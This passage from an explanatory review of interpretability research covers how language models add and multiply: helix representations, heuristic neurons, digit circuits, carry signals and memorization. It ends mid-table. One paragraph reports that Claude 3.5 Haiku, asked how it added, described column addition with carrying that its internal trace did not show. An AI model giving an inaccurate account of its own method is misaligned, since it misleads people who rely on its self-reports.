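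Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a model uses circles, rather than adding numbers along a line, because circles protect against noise. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers, with an R² of 0.997. When they added along this line, they got fewer than 20 per cent of sums below 100 right, whereas GPT-J got more than 80 per cent. Even a line that fits this well is too imprecise to separate 57 from 58, but a circle with period 2 places them on opposite sides.

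### How a cosine could be mistaken for a rule

If neurons read from a helix, we can calculate which labels they should get. The following argument is only arithmetic, not an experimental result.

Imagine a neuron whose input, for a sum with the result *s*, is

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(s-8)}{10}\right)$$

The neuron's input is 1 when the result ends in 8, 0.81 when it ends in 7 or 9, 0.31 when it ends in 6 or 0, and negative for the other five digits. If the neuron activates only when its input is above 0.9, it responds only to results ending in 8, and a plot of its activations would look like a residue rule.

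The matching procedure of Nikankin and colleagues would give the neuron the same label, "ends in 8", even if its threshold were zero. The procedure uses only the sums that activate the neuron most strongly, and takes as many as the rule covers. "Ends in 8" covers a tenth of all sums, and the neuron's strongest tenth all end in 8. With the threshold at zero, the neuron would also just meet the 60 per cent requirement for the label "even result", because it would be active on results that end in 6, 7, 8, 9 or 0, and three of these five digits are even. One wave could therefore produce several labels, none of which describes a wave.

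Range rules are a more difficult case. If a neuron follows a cosine with period 100 that peaks at 165, and counts as active above 0.58, it is active from 150 to 180, like the range rule in the earlier example, but also from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. A plot of only the results between 100 and 200 would hide this. The matching procedure would still not label the neuron with the range rule, at least for subtractions with numbers up to 300. Small differences are more common than large ones, so more than half of the subtractions that activate the neuron most would have results around 65, and only a third would have results between 150 and 180.

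A wave with period 100 would more naturally count as a digit pattern. If it peaks between 64 and 65, the tenth of results where it is strongest are those with 6 as the tens digit. The neuron that Nikankin and colleagues give as an example of this pattern favours the tokens 164, 163, 464 and 363, as such a wave would. Their example of a range rule favours 254, 255, 253 and 256, but not 155 or 355, so it cannot come from a wave with period 100 alone.

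A true range rule therefore needs another term. A straight-line term would favour the highest or the lowest of the three intervals, but never the middle one. A second wave with period 200 that also peaks at 165 would work, because it adds 1 there and subtracts 1 at 65 and 265. The helix has no such wave, although Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 200 was a common period in the neurons' effects on logits. They suggested that it might separate numbers below 100 from those above. One could test whether the range neurons are parts of waves by following each one over all results up to 999. A neuron that is active again at regular intervals is part of a wave, but if it is active in only one interval, the range rule is the simpler description.

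Some residue rules fit the helix even less well. Waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 all repeat every 100 numbers, so they cannot distinguish 11, which is divisible by 11, from 111, which is not. Yet Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to remainders on division by 11 and 13. Either the models also use other periods, or these neurons follow rules separate from the trigonometric algorithm, or the criteria for labelling neurons are too loose.

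### Periodic neurons in Llama

The strongest evidence for waves in a Llama model came in May 2026. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gave a detailed account of the layer-18 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that behave alike across ordinary addition and questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this instead of rotating around the circle of twelve on which it represents months.

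Feucht and colleagues trained probes for every period up to 150 and could reliably recover only 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They found no sign of periods 11 or 13, which makes the corresponding residue rules harder to explain as parts of a wave. They then identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, that write to the part of the state where the sum appears. Ablating these neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Ablating all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86 per cent.

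The 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each period, and the neurons in a group also write to the circle with that period. For 18 + 4, each neuron in the period-5 group adds an arrow on that circle, and the arrow's length depends on the neuron's activation. No single arrow has to point to the position of 22, but their sum does. The group computes an angle even though its individual neurons look like residue rules.

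Another finding supports the argument about period 100. When the researchers copied the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, 14 became more likely, as they expected, but so did 114, and 114 was sometimes the more likely of the two. They suggest that the model never has to represent hundreds when it deals with months. Waves that all repeat every 100 numbers would produce this confusion between 14 and 114.

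The team also found a possible way for the model to combine the two numbers. Each Llama neuron multiplies two readings of the running state. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons had one reading that depended on the starting point and another that depended on the number of steps. Multiplying a cosine of one number by a cosine of the other is part of the Clock. But for ordinary addition, both readings in all 28 neurons depended on both numbers, so this evidence doesn't apply to sums such as 18 + 4.

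Some findings don't fit the formula neatly. Two of the neurons deal with whether the answer is odd or even, and ablating both moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours. One is active when an even number and an odd number are added. The other is active for two even numbers but not for two odd ones, whereas a cosine of the sum would treat those cases alike because both sums are even. When the researchers edited the waves to change the model's answer, they also had to make them ten times their normal size. They take this as a sign that the waves alone may not fully control the later layers.

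### What the angles leave out

Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that GPT-J has helices for *a* and *b* before the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 and a helix for *a* + *b* after them. They suspect that these layers use the trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate that calculation. This is the largest gap in the helix study, because the calculation is the central step of the proposed algorithm, and it means their evidence does not fully support the name "Clock". The layers might instead use something like the Pizza, or many separate rules whose combined output happens to lie on a helix, since any method that gets the sum right could produce the angle of the sum. This is a general problem for evidence from inside networks, because finding that a model represents an answer may never settle how the model computed it.

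Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that in some Pizza networks, the MLP has to convert half the angle of the sum into the full angle. It does this by approximating an integral, with many neurons each supplying a small part. Researchers who studied these neurons separately would find it very hard to recognize them as parts of one formula.

In Llama3.1-8B, the helix of the sum explained less of the state at the last position than in the two older models. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to the product in Llama's neurons, which could allow methods that the older models lack. They also note that some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B looked unlike any in GPT-J. These differences are less of a problem for the trigonometric reading now that periodic groups have been found in Llama. The groups with periods of 20 and 50, which the helix omits, may account for part of the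 poor fit. But nobody has shown that a helix with more periods would fit Llama as well as the current one fits the older models.

The two studies also cover different arithmetic problems. The evidence for the helix comes from operands below 100, while the evidence for the heuristics covers all four operations and operands up to 300. The main direction of variation in GPT-J's number representations jumps sharply at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A trigonometric account of small additions could therefore be right without explaining "226 − 68 =", and the helix does worse on multiplication and division.

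Nikankin and colleagues argue that Fourier features can only be part of the mechanism, because many of the rules they found are not periodic. For example, one neuron in layer 30 of the 32 in Llama3-8B is labelled "result between 4 and 6" and "result 005", and the three tokens it favours most are "5", "005" and "05". Waves could in principle single out one number, but only by combining many frequencies, and here a single neuron does it. Still, a neuron so close to the output may only be turning an answer into the right tokens, and earlier layers could have found that answer with angles.

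Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods in the same model. Beckmann and Queloz describe such mixtures as typical of language models, in which compact circuits work in parallel with simpler heuristics. A model could use waves to find the last digit and the position within a hundred, and separate range rules to decide which hundred it is. Other models must need further steps. Gemma-2-9B, for example, receives each digit as a separate token, so it has to combine the digits before it can place the whole number on a helix.

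## The case that the rules are parts of digit-by-digit circuits

*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) argues that Llama3-8B adds digit by digit, even though it receives a number such as 347 as a single token. On this account, separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer in parallel. ("Modular" here means built from separate modules and does not refer to clock-face addition.) The range and residue rules would then be parts of these digit circuits.

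### Finding neurons for each digit

The team used 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers, each preceded by a worked example. All the answers had three digits. The team excluded problems that needed a carry, because a carry makes one digit of the answer depend on the digits to its right. The main experiments covered Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and Olmo 2 7B, which all have a single token for each number involved and solved at least 99 per cent of the problems.

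To find neurons for the units digit, the researchers grouped the sums by their pair of units digits. For example, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 belong together, because the units column is 7 + 1 in both. A neuron that responds alike within each group but differently across groups probably has something to do with the units column. The Fisher score measures this:

$$F = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

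Here *n_c* is the number of sums in group *c*, *μ_c* and *σ_c*² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in that group, and *μ* is its mean over all the sums. The numerator is the variation between groups and the denominator is the variation within them, so a score of 1 means that the digit pair accounts for half of the neuron's variation. The team tried seven thresholds between 0.4 and 1 and reported the best one for each circuit. For addition in Llama3-8B, these were 0.6 for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds, so the digit pair had to account for at least a third to nearly half of a neuron's variation, depending on the circuit.

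The circuits include neurons that hold a digit of the input as well as neurons that hold a digit of the answer. One neuron in the units circuit, for example, responds when the second number ends in 2. A neuron can therefore have a high score without doing any addition.

Baeumel and colleagues also point out that the three circuits consist largely of different neurons, with less than 2 per cent overlap at thresholds of 0.7 and above. The way neurons are scored makes this almost inevitable. Digits in different columns vary independently in these sums, so the shares of a neuron's variation that they explain can't add up to more than about 100 per cent. If a neuron scored 0.7 for two columns, those columns would together explain 82 per cent of its variation. If it scored above 1 for both, they would have to explain more than 100 per cent.

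### Swapping one digit between two sums

Swapping activations between prompts gives better evidence. To illustrate the method, the paper describes a run on 347 + 231 = 578 in which the units circuit gets its activations from 261 + 512 = 773. The model then answers 573, with the 3 from the second sum. Both original answers have 7 as their tens digit, so this example shows that the swap left the hundreds digit unchanged but can't show the same for the tens digit.

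The actual test pairs were stricter. In each pair, one number was the same in both sums and the other differed in every digit, as in 123 + 456 = 579 and 123 + 562 = 685. All three digits of the answers then differ too, and one can combine them in eight ways. Swapping the units circuit into the first sum should give 575, swapping the tens circuit should give 589, and swapping the hundreds circuit should give 679. The team made the swaps in layers 15 to 24 of Llama3-8B, starting where attention heads bring in the number that differs, and counted how often the model's answer changed to the intended one:

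| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama3-8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama3-70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama3-70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These figures are for pairs in which the second number differed. When the first number differed, most results were similar, but the rate for the tens digit in Llama3-70B's subtractions was only 3.5 per cent.

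A rate of 51 per cent is high for a specific wrong answer that the model would otherwise almost never give. In the hundreds swap for Llama3-8B's additions, the average probability of the intended answer rose from 0.23 to 45.79 per cent, and no other combination of digits gained much more than 5 points. Swapping one circuit mainly changes its own digit, so the circuits also act as controls for each other.

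The units swap was less precise. The intended answer gained 31 points, but the answer that also took its tens digit from the other sum gained 11. The original answer lost 79 points, while the seven other combinations gained only 49 in total. The remaining 30 points must have gone to tokens outside the eight combinations, such as numbers with a digit from neither sum. About 25 points also went to such tokens in the tens and hundreds swaps. So a swap often disrupted the calculation instead of replacing just one digit.

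The circuits are also large. In Llama3-8B, an average of 60.3 per cent of the neurons in each relevant layer, or about 8,600, belong to at least one of the three addition circuits. Nikankin and colleagues needed only 200 per layer, about 1.5 per cent, to preserve most of the model's performance.

Part of the difference comes from how the two teams chose neurons. Baeumel and colleagues used the Fisher score, which picks out neurons whose activation varies with the digits, even if nothing later depends on them. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the answer. The teams also found different amounts of overlap between the neurons for addition and those for subtraction. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each digit and layer, Baeumel and colleagues found an average overlap of only 9 to 20 per cent, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found mostly the same neurons for both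 operations.

The tests also treat the neurons outside the circuit differently. Nikankin and colleagues set the neurons they left out to their average values, so they no longer favoured any particular answer. In a swap, every neuron outside the circuit still supports the original answer, and the swapped neurons have to outweigh that support. This could be part of why large circuits worked best, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues usually changed the last digit as intended by adjusting only about 100 neurons. They had the most trouble with the hundreds digit, which was the easiest to swap here. It therefore seems that individual digits of the answer can be controlled separately, but it is less clear that most of a layer helps produce them.

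The results differed for Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes one digit at a time. Just before it writes the first digit of the answer, 70 to 90 per cent of the neurons in its later layers belong to the hundreds circuit. A tens circuit appears for a few layers and may help the model predict a carry. There is no units circuit at that point, since the model can compute that digit later.

### What happens to the carry

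Circuits that added each column without information about carries would get roughly 70 per cent of random three-digit sums wrong, because that many need a carry into the tens or hundreds column. Llama3-8B gets nearly all such sums right, so something in the model must handle carries.

Baeumel and colleagues tested whether each digit's circuit controls only that digit or also the carry into the next column. They swapped the units circuit from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. In 347 + 415, 7 + 5 makes 12, so the units digit is 2 and the tens column gets an extra 1. After the swap, 578 should become 582 if the units circuit also controls the carry, and 572 if it controls only its own digit. Across 200 pairs, answers like 572 gained clearly more probability than answers like 582. The tens circuit gave the same result: after a swap from 347 + 482 = 829 into the same sum, the model favoured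 answers like 528 over answers like 628.

The result is evidence against the model closely copying column addition, in which the units column determines what to add to the tens. The tens neurons in later layers could have changed in response to the swapped units neurons, but the tens digit mostly stayed the same. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms probably detect and process carries.

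However, their selection method made this outcome likely, because they chose the neurons using sums without carries. A neuron that activates only when the units digits add up to 10 or more would have been inactive on all of those sums, so it could not have been included in the units circuit, even if it worked closely with it. The test also doesn't show where the model handles carries. Other neurons might detect them, or the tens circuit might use the units digits of both numbers to work out whether to add 1.

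Other researchers have looked for a carry in the running state itself. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a test that runs a model on 17 + 25 but replaces the supposed carry signal with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the signal does represent the carry, the answer should fall from 42 to 32. The standard method of finding such a signal, rotating the running state's coordinates until one of them behaves like a carry, does not work for Llama3.1-8B.

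Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that a slightly more flexible search does produce a signal that passes the test. But when they removed the two directions it used from the running state, the model still got 98.8 per cent of two-digit additions right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. One direction only separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and the other could push the answer up or down by 10. The search had joined the two, though the model itself does not seem to connect them. The digit swaps are less open to this problem, because they replace the activations of whole neurons instead of searching for a combination of directions that gives the desired result.

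*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) intervened on a learned carry signal, and the results did not support a simple account of carrying either. These failures don't show that the models lack the information, since each search covers only certain ways of storing it. Transformers can learn an explicit carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned one for multiplication when its training data had a suitable format, and suggests that ordinary language training never forces a model to carry systematically.

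### Which rules belong to which digit

If the heuristic neurons are parts of digit circuits, each type of rule should turn up in the circuit for the digit it depends on. Baeumel and colleagues looked at the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit in each layer from 15 to 24, and many of them followed patterns like those in the earlier study. For example, the units circuit included a neuron for even results and one for results ending in 6, and the hundreds circuit included one for results from 900 to 999. The researchers suggest that heuristic neurons may be rough, single-neuron versions of the steps for computing one digit, so that the rules and the circuits describe the same process.

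Some of this sorting is automatic. Whether a number is even depends only on its last digit, so a neuron for even results will score well for the units digit and badly for the hundreds digit. Rules that depend on more than one digit are more informative. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 depends on both the hundreds and tens digits, which the circuits are supposed to handle separately, and a remainder on division by 11 depends on all three digits. If many of the important neurons follow rules like these, the digit-by-digit account leaves out a lot. The team describes its analysis as small and qualitative and did not count such cases.

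### Size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model could also avoid carrying by estimating the size of the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found signs of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in October 2024. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLPs that is easier to interpret. It has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active at any time. For a given prompt, they could then trace which features activated which others on the way to the answer.

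For 36 + 59, the trace splits into two main paths:

| Step | Size path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Read the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Combine them | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | It is near 92 | It ends in 5 |

The model then combines the paths' results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the model can get the tens digit right without representing the carried 1. This works only if the estimate is within 4 of the right answer, because 90 is equally close to 85 and 95.

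When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described column addition, including carrying the 1. The trace for that conversation contained the same features as before, and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model had no insight into its own method. It had presumably learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text.

The Anthropic team also suppressed the model's features for "ends in 6". This disrupted the last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, and the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the 8 is what 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so we can't infer much from the exact digits. Suppressing the size features disrupted the size path but left most of the last-digit path intact.

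The features for digit pairs amount to a stored table of one-digit sums, which a network might need because a simple neuron cannot detect a sum such as 5 directly. Such a neuron adds a value from each of the two numbers and activates if the total is above a threshold. To detect a sum of 5, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must both be above the threshold. But the same four values also make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those must be above it too, though neither sum is 5. Features for particular pairs provide an intermediate step. Llama's neurons multiply two values, so this argument does not apply to them.

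Each entry in the table helps with many inputs, so the table isn't a lookup table of sums. An entry is closer to a subroutine in a program than to a memorized answer. The feature for 6 and 9 works in either order and applies to 200 of the 10,000 additions with numbers below 100. It is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

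The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the replacement model only approximates the original. The researchers also grouped the features by hand. Because the training favours features that are rarely active, it might split one smooth wave into many separate features, so the paths don't rule out an underlying helix.

Llama3-8B may combine its partial results differently. Swapping the units circuit of 347 + 415 into 347 + 231 changes the last digit to 2 but should leave any estimate of the size near 578. Taking the closest number that ends in 2 would then give 582, which is 4 away, rather than 572, which is 6 away. With other digits, the closest number would keep the old tens digit. If the digits were evenly spread, this method would keep and change the tens digit equally often, yet answers like 572, which keep it, gained clearly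 more. This suggests that Llama3-8B doesn't derive the tens digit solely from a size estimate and a last digit. Sorting the carry tests by the gap between the old and new last digits would sharpen the comparison.

### When the information appears

Column addition follows a fixed order of steps, so Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, looked for a similar order in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a version of Llama3-8B trained further to follow instructions. Yan trained linear probes on the running state at the last position in each of the model's 32 layers.

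Probes could detect the form of the problem first. By layer 14, a probe trained on two-digit sums could tell *a* + *b* from *b* + *a* and *a* + *a* almost perfectly, even for four-digit numbers. Probes for carries improved from about layer 14 and were nearly perfect by layer 19. Probes for the sum improved sharply around layer 16 and also levelled off by layer 19. Probes for the separate digits of the answer did well only after about layer 28. Yan also used the logit lens and found that the correct token first ranked above all others between layers 23 and 31.

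Yan sees this sequence as evidence of structured computation rather than rote memorization. The layers match fairly well with those where the digit swaps worked, but the sequence is weak evidence for column addition. Carries and sums became readable at nearly the same depth, so the model may not need the carry to find the sum. A probe might also infer the carry from the answer, since 347 + 415 can end in 2 only if 7 + 5 produced a carry.

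It is also doubtful that the model finds the whole sum before its digits. Each probe for the sum had to distinguish ten neighbouring numbers, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit. So the last digit was readable by layer 19 when the other two were fixed. The probes for separate digits had to work across all kinds of three-digit answers and were trained on fewer examples, which may be why they succeeded so late. Yan acknowledges that all of this evidence is correlational.

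### Is a division of labour enough?

Baeumel et al. and Lindsey et al. both describe parallel groups of neurons or features with fixed functions. Baeumel et al. see an organized process that may contain the heuristics, while Lindsey et al. call the parallel paths themselves heuristics.

A fixed division of labour among the rules isn't enough to show that they are parts of digit-by-digit circuits, because a heuristic ensemble can have one too. In the toy vote for 158, two rules dealt with the size of the answer and one with its last digit. The two paths for 36 + 59 also work as a vote, since neither path uses the other's result.

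The case for an algorithm is stronger if the same few instructions cover every sum. For two-digit numbers, the instructions could be to estimate the sum to within 4, look up its last digit in a ten-by-ten table, and choose the number closest to the estimate that ends in that digit. Anyone who followed these instructions would always get the right answer, and the instructions are much shorter than a list of rules. They also resemble Levesque's Book B, which contains a small table of digit sums.

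Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to come close to this for the last digit, since the digit pairs form a regular list. The size path is less regular. The trace for 36 + 59 includes features centred near 36, 57, 60 and 92, with varying precision, and no known scheme generates them all. The model may get a precise enough estimate only by combining many overlapping features. In that case the overall method would be an algorithm with a heuristic ensemble as one of its steps.

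The two-path method also becomes impractical for longer numbers. Estimating a sum to within 4 is manageable when the sum is about 100, but when it is about a million, the error would have to be below 0.0005 per cent. Separate circuits for each digit don't need such a precise estimate, but they do need the right carries. How Llama3-8B computes the carries is still unknown, and without that step the digit circuits are a complete method only for additions with no carries.

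## The case for coarse memorization, and the case that there is no sharp line

The trigonometric and digit-by-digit accounts both treat the neurons' rules as parts of something more orderly. The same rules can also look like entries in a lookup table that stores patterns instead of individual sums. Nikankin and colleagues come close to this reading when they describe the bag of heuristics as a combination of "many memorized rules" and build on the view of neurons as key-value memories.

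### A table of patterns

A plain lookup table for adding two numbers below 100 needs 10,000 entries. Two smaller tables can together replace it. The first has 100 entries and gives the last digit of the sum for each pair of last digits. The second divides the numbers into 20 blocks of five (0 to 4, 5 to 9 and so on) and has 400 entries, which give the range of the sum for each pair of blocks.

For 36 + 59, the first table gives a last digit of 5. In the second, a number from 35 to 39 plus a number from 55 to 59 gives a sum from 90 to 98. Only 95 in that range ends in 5. Every range in the second table contains nine consecutive numbers, so no last digit occurs twice and the two tables always leave exactly one answer.

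Unlike a plain table, these 500 entries also generalize. Someone who filled in the first table from 100 suitable examples would know the last digit of the other 9,900 sums too. So a table of patterns is not strictly a lookup table. It is memorization only in the sense that the network stores its rules instead of working them out. But that is also true of a child who has learned to carry, and of the person in Levesque's example who memorizes Book B.

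If the patterns become narrow enough, using them is memorization in the strict sense. With blocks of one number instead of five, the second table would have 10,000 entries and be a plain table of sums. Some parts of the ensemble in Llama3-8B, such as the multi-result neurons for division, are close to this.

Some evidence counts against a plain table but not against a table of patterns. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports a search of a model family's public post-training data (the examples used after the main training on text) for 98 test additions of each length. The data contained 76 of the two-digit sums, one of the four-digit sums (9999 + 1) and none of the six-digit sums. The search did not cover the main training text. Even if a sum appeared nowhere in training, the model could have learned each of its patterns from other sums.

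*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports that, in a small Llama model with extra training on arithmetic, a linear probe at the answer position could read the last digit of each operand but could hardly read the last digit of the sum. A table of patterns would explain this result, because the operands' digits are enough to find the right entry. However, a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in another form, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found a representation of the sum in larger models.

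*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) goes further and argues that feed-forward layers cannot calculate exactly, so they have to store arithmetic patterns. Its evidence includes measurements showing that the answer improves steadily from layer to layer. But a transformer that runs an algorithm also builds its answer layer by layer. The paper also requires a true algorithm to work for any valid input, and a network of fixed size cannot meet that requirement whatever method it uses.

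### Shortcuts in multiplication

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed case for coarse memorization in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*. They argue that models learn shortcuts from a few input digits to one digit of the answer. To test this, they trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers with three to five digits, presented each digit as a separate token, and measured accuracy for each digit of the answer.

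The models got the first and last digits right more than 95 per cent of the time, with training sets of 6,480 to 64,800 examples. In the middle of the longer answers, accuracy fell to about 10 per cent, the same as guessing. A plain lookup table could not produce this result, because even the largest training set contained fewer than one in 100,000 of the 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers.

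Deng and colleagues explain the pattern by how well the best shortcuts work at each position. They keep only some of the input digits, set the others to zero, multiply, and check how often the result has the right digit in that position. The last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on the 7 and the 8. Their product is 56, so the answer ends in 6. The leading digits give a fairly good but imperfect estimate of the first digit. For 93 × 47, they give 90 × 40 = 3,600, but the answer is 4,371. The middle digits depend on several products and carries, so no shortcut that uses only a few digits works well.

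This fits the accuracy curve, but a model that had only partly learned long multiplication would fit it too. The middle columns have the most products to add and the most carries, so they have the most chances for mistakes. The shortcut for the last digit is also the correct first step of long multiplication. Deng and colleagues measured only the models' answers, not what happened inside the networks, so they can't tell which of the two produced the curve.

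In another experiment, Deng and colleagues changed the task so that the right answer was two, four or eight times the product. Accuracy never fell by more than 3.7 points, even though the models had presumably seen far more ordinary multiplication in their earlier training. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that difficulty depends on how varied the possible answers are, regardless of what the rule means. The result is some evidence for pattern learning, although a model that could already multiply might also learn the extra doubling easily.

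The last experiment by Deng and colleagues makes it harder to treat memorized patterns and algorithms as alternatives. Models that multiplied two-digit numbers in a single step got 73.1 per cent right. Models trained to write out Egyptian multiplication, a method based on repeated doubling, in eight steps got 98.3 per cent right. Deng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smaller variety of possible answers at each step. The model may only recall a pattern at each step, but the whole sequence is still Egyptian multiplication, which is an algorithm.

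### Weights that serve few purposes

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) provide a different kind of evidence in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They wanted to separate the parts of a model that many kinds of text rely on from the parts that only a few passages need. They used curvature, which describes how steeply the model's average error rises when its weights change in a particular direction. The average rises steeply if many inputs rely on that direction, but barely rises if only a few do, because the large errors on those few are averaged over all the inputs.

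The team estimated curvature for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from about 20 million tokens. At layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1 per cent more strongly to memorized passages than to ordinary text, while the most sharply curved tenth responded 26 per cent more strongly to ordinary text. When the researchers removed flat directions from the weights, the model reproduced much less of its training text. It also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but not at logical reasoning or answering questions from a text in the prompt. Performance fell more on tasks that activated the removed directions more strongly.

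Merullo and colleagues place arithmetic on a continuum between memorization and generalization. But curvature measures how widely the model uses a direction, not how it computes the answer. If sums were rare in the sample, the neurons of a trigonometric algorithm would have curvature as low as a lookup table's. The experiment therefore shows that arithmetic uses specialized parts of the model, but those parts could implement either an algorithm or a lookup table.

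### Counting the rules

If tables can store broader or narrower patterns, and algorithms can consist of lookups, then "lookup table", "heuristic ensemble" and "algorithm" may name regions of a single scale. Counting the rules needed to pick out a result shows how this would work. The count below is only arithmetic, and it assumes that every rule works perfectly.

Suppose the answer is a whole number from 0 to *N* − 1. With a separate rule for each result, a network needs *N* rules. Alternatively, it can have one rule for each band of width *m* and one for each remainder on division by *m*. Each band contains every remainder exactly once, so only one number gets both votes. With *m* = 10, for instance, 158 is the only number from 150 to 159 that ends in 8. The number of rules is

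$$R = \frac{N}{m} + m$$

For 1,000 possible results and *m* = 10, this gives 110 rules. For a million results and *m* = 1,000, it gives 2,000, the fewest this scheme allows, because the best value of *m* is the square root of *N*.

A third option is one rule for each digit in each place. Three places need 30 rules, which cover 1,000 results, and six places need 60, which cover a million. The rules are the same kinds as before. "The hundreds digit is 1" is a range rule for results from 100 to 199, and "ends in 8" is a residue rule. "The tens digit is 5" combines the two, since it means the remainder on division by 100 is between 50 and 59. The network can still add up the votes in any order, and 158 is the only number that gets all three. This option needs fewer rules because the rule for a tens digit of 5 covers 50 to 59, 150 to 159 and eight other bands that each needed their own rule before.

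Other schemes lie in between. A number can be written with any number of digits if each digit has enough possible values, and each choice gives a different count for a million results:

| Digits in each number | Possible values of each digit | Rules needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 |

The first row is a table with one entry for each result. A table of operand pairs would be larger, with 500,500 entries just for sums up to 999. The second row is the scheme with bands and remainders, and the last is ordinary decimal notation. The counts don't show a point where an ensemble becomes an algorithm.

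However, the count leaves out the work of detecting the patterns. A rule can vote for results with 5 as the tens digit only if the network has already computed that the tens digit is 5. In a sum, that digit depends on the tens digits of both operands and any carry from the units. If the network finds remainders by looking up pairs of operand remainders, it needs 100 stored pairs for division by 10 and a million for division by 1,000. The scheme with 2,000 rules could therefore depend on a very large table.

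Decimal addition can use the same small table in every column, with each column passing its carry to the next. The table has 200 entries, two for each pair of digits, one with an incoming carry and one without. If a network is organized this way, the 60 digit rules are the output of positional arithmetic. If it isn't, the rules could get their information from 60 unrelated detectors, and there would still be 60 rules. The rule count is therefore a good argument for a gradual scale in the final vote. It is a weaker argument for one in the detection stage, where whether a network passes on a carry looks more like a difference in kind, though a network might do this reliably in only some columns.

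### One scale or several?

The idea of a continuum between memorization and generalization is older than the research on arithmetic neurons. *Exploring the Memorization-Generalization Continuum in Deep Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with English verbs. Someone who knows "kissed" can work out "missed", but has to memorize "went". The paper gives each training example a consistency score, based on how accurately a network handles it when it is left out of training. The score ranks examples rather than mechanisms, so a high score for 36 + 59 would show that training on other sums helps a network answer it, but not how.

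*the memorization generalization spectrum and learning*, an essay on LessWrong, treats a network as a collection of circuits that each contribute evidence about the answer, and ranks them by how much each reduces the error relative to its complexity. An entry for 36 + 59 answers one of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A rule for numbers ending in 6 and 9, in that order, applies to 100 of those sums and narrows down each answer. If both take equally complex circuits, the rule will usually be more efficient, though it never gives a full answer. A network whose total complexity is limited would do best to use the most efficient circuits first and memorize individual cases only with the capacity that is left.

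The essay calls this picture extremely reductive. Training does not simply find circuits in order of efficiency, since networks that learn modular addition often memorize examples before they find the general circuits. The picture also adds up the complexity of the circuits as if they were separate, so it overstates the complexity of rules that share a short description, such as the 110 rules for bands and last digits. Those rules look like an ensemble when counted but like an algorithm when measured by description length. The claim that there is only one scale therefore depends on the choice of measure.

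A continuous scale could also have natural gaps. *Memorization-generalization in practice*, from the same series, predicts that as noise gradually degrades a simple trained network, the measured efficiency will mostly stay level but change abruptly each time the noise disables another group of circuits. If experiments on arithmetic found such steps, researchers could draw lines in the gaps between groups. A smooth curve would be better evidence that there is no sharp line.

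### Several mechanisms in one network

A scale might suggest that each network has a single place on it. Beckmann and Queloz argue instead that one network can contain mechanisms from many levels, which work in parallel and can support or override one another. At the bottom of their hierarchy are memorized passages and shallow heuristics. Above these they distinguish three kinds of understanding:

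| Kind of understanding | What the network has learned | Example |
|---|---|---|
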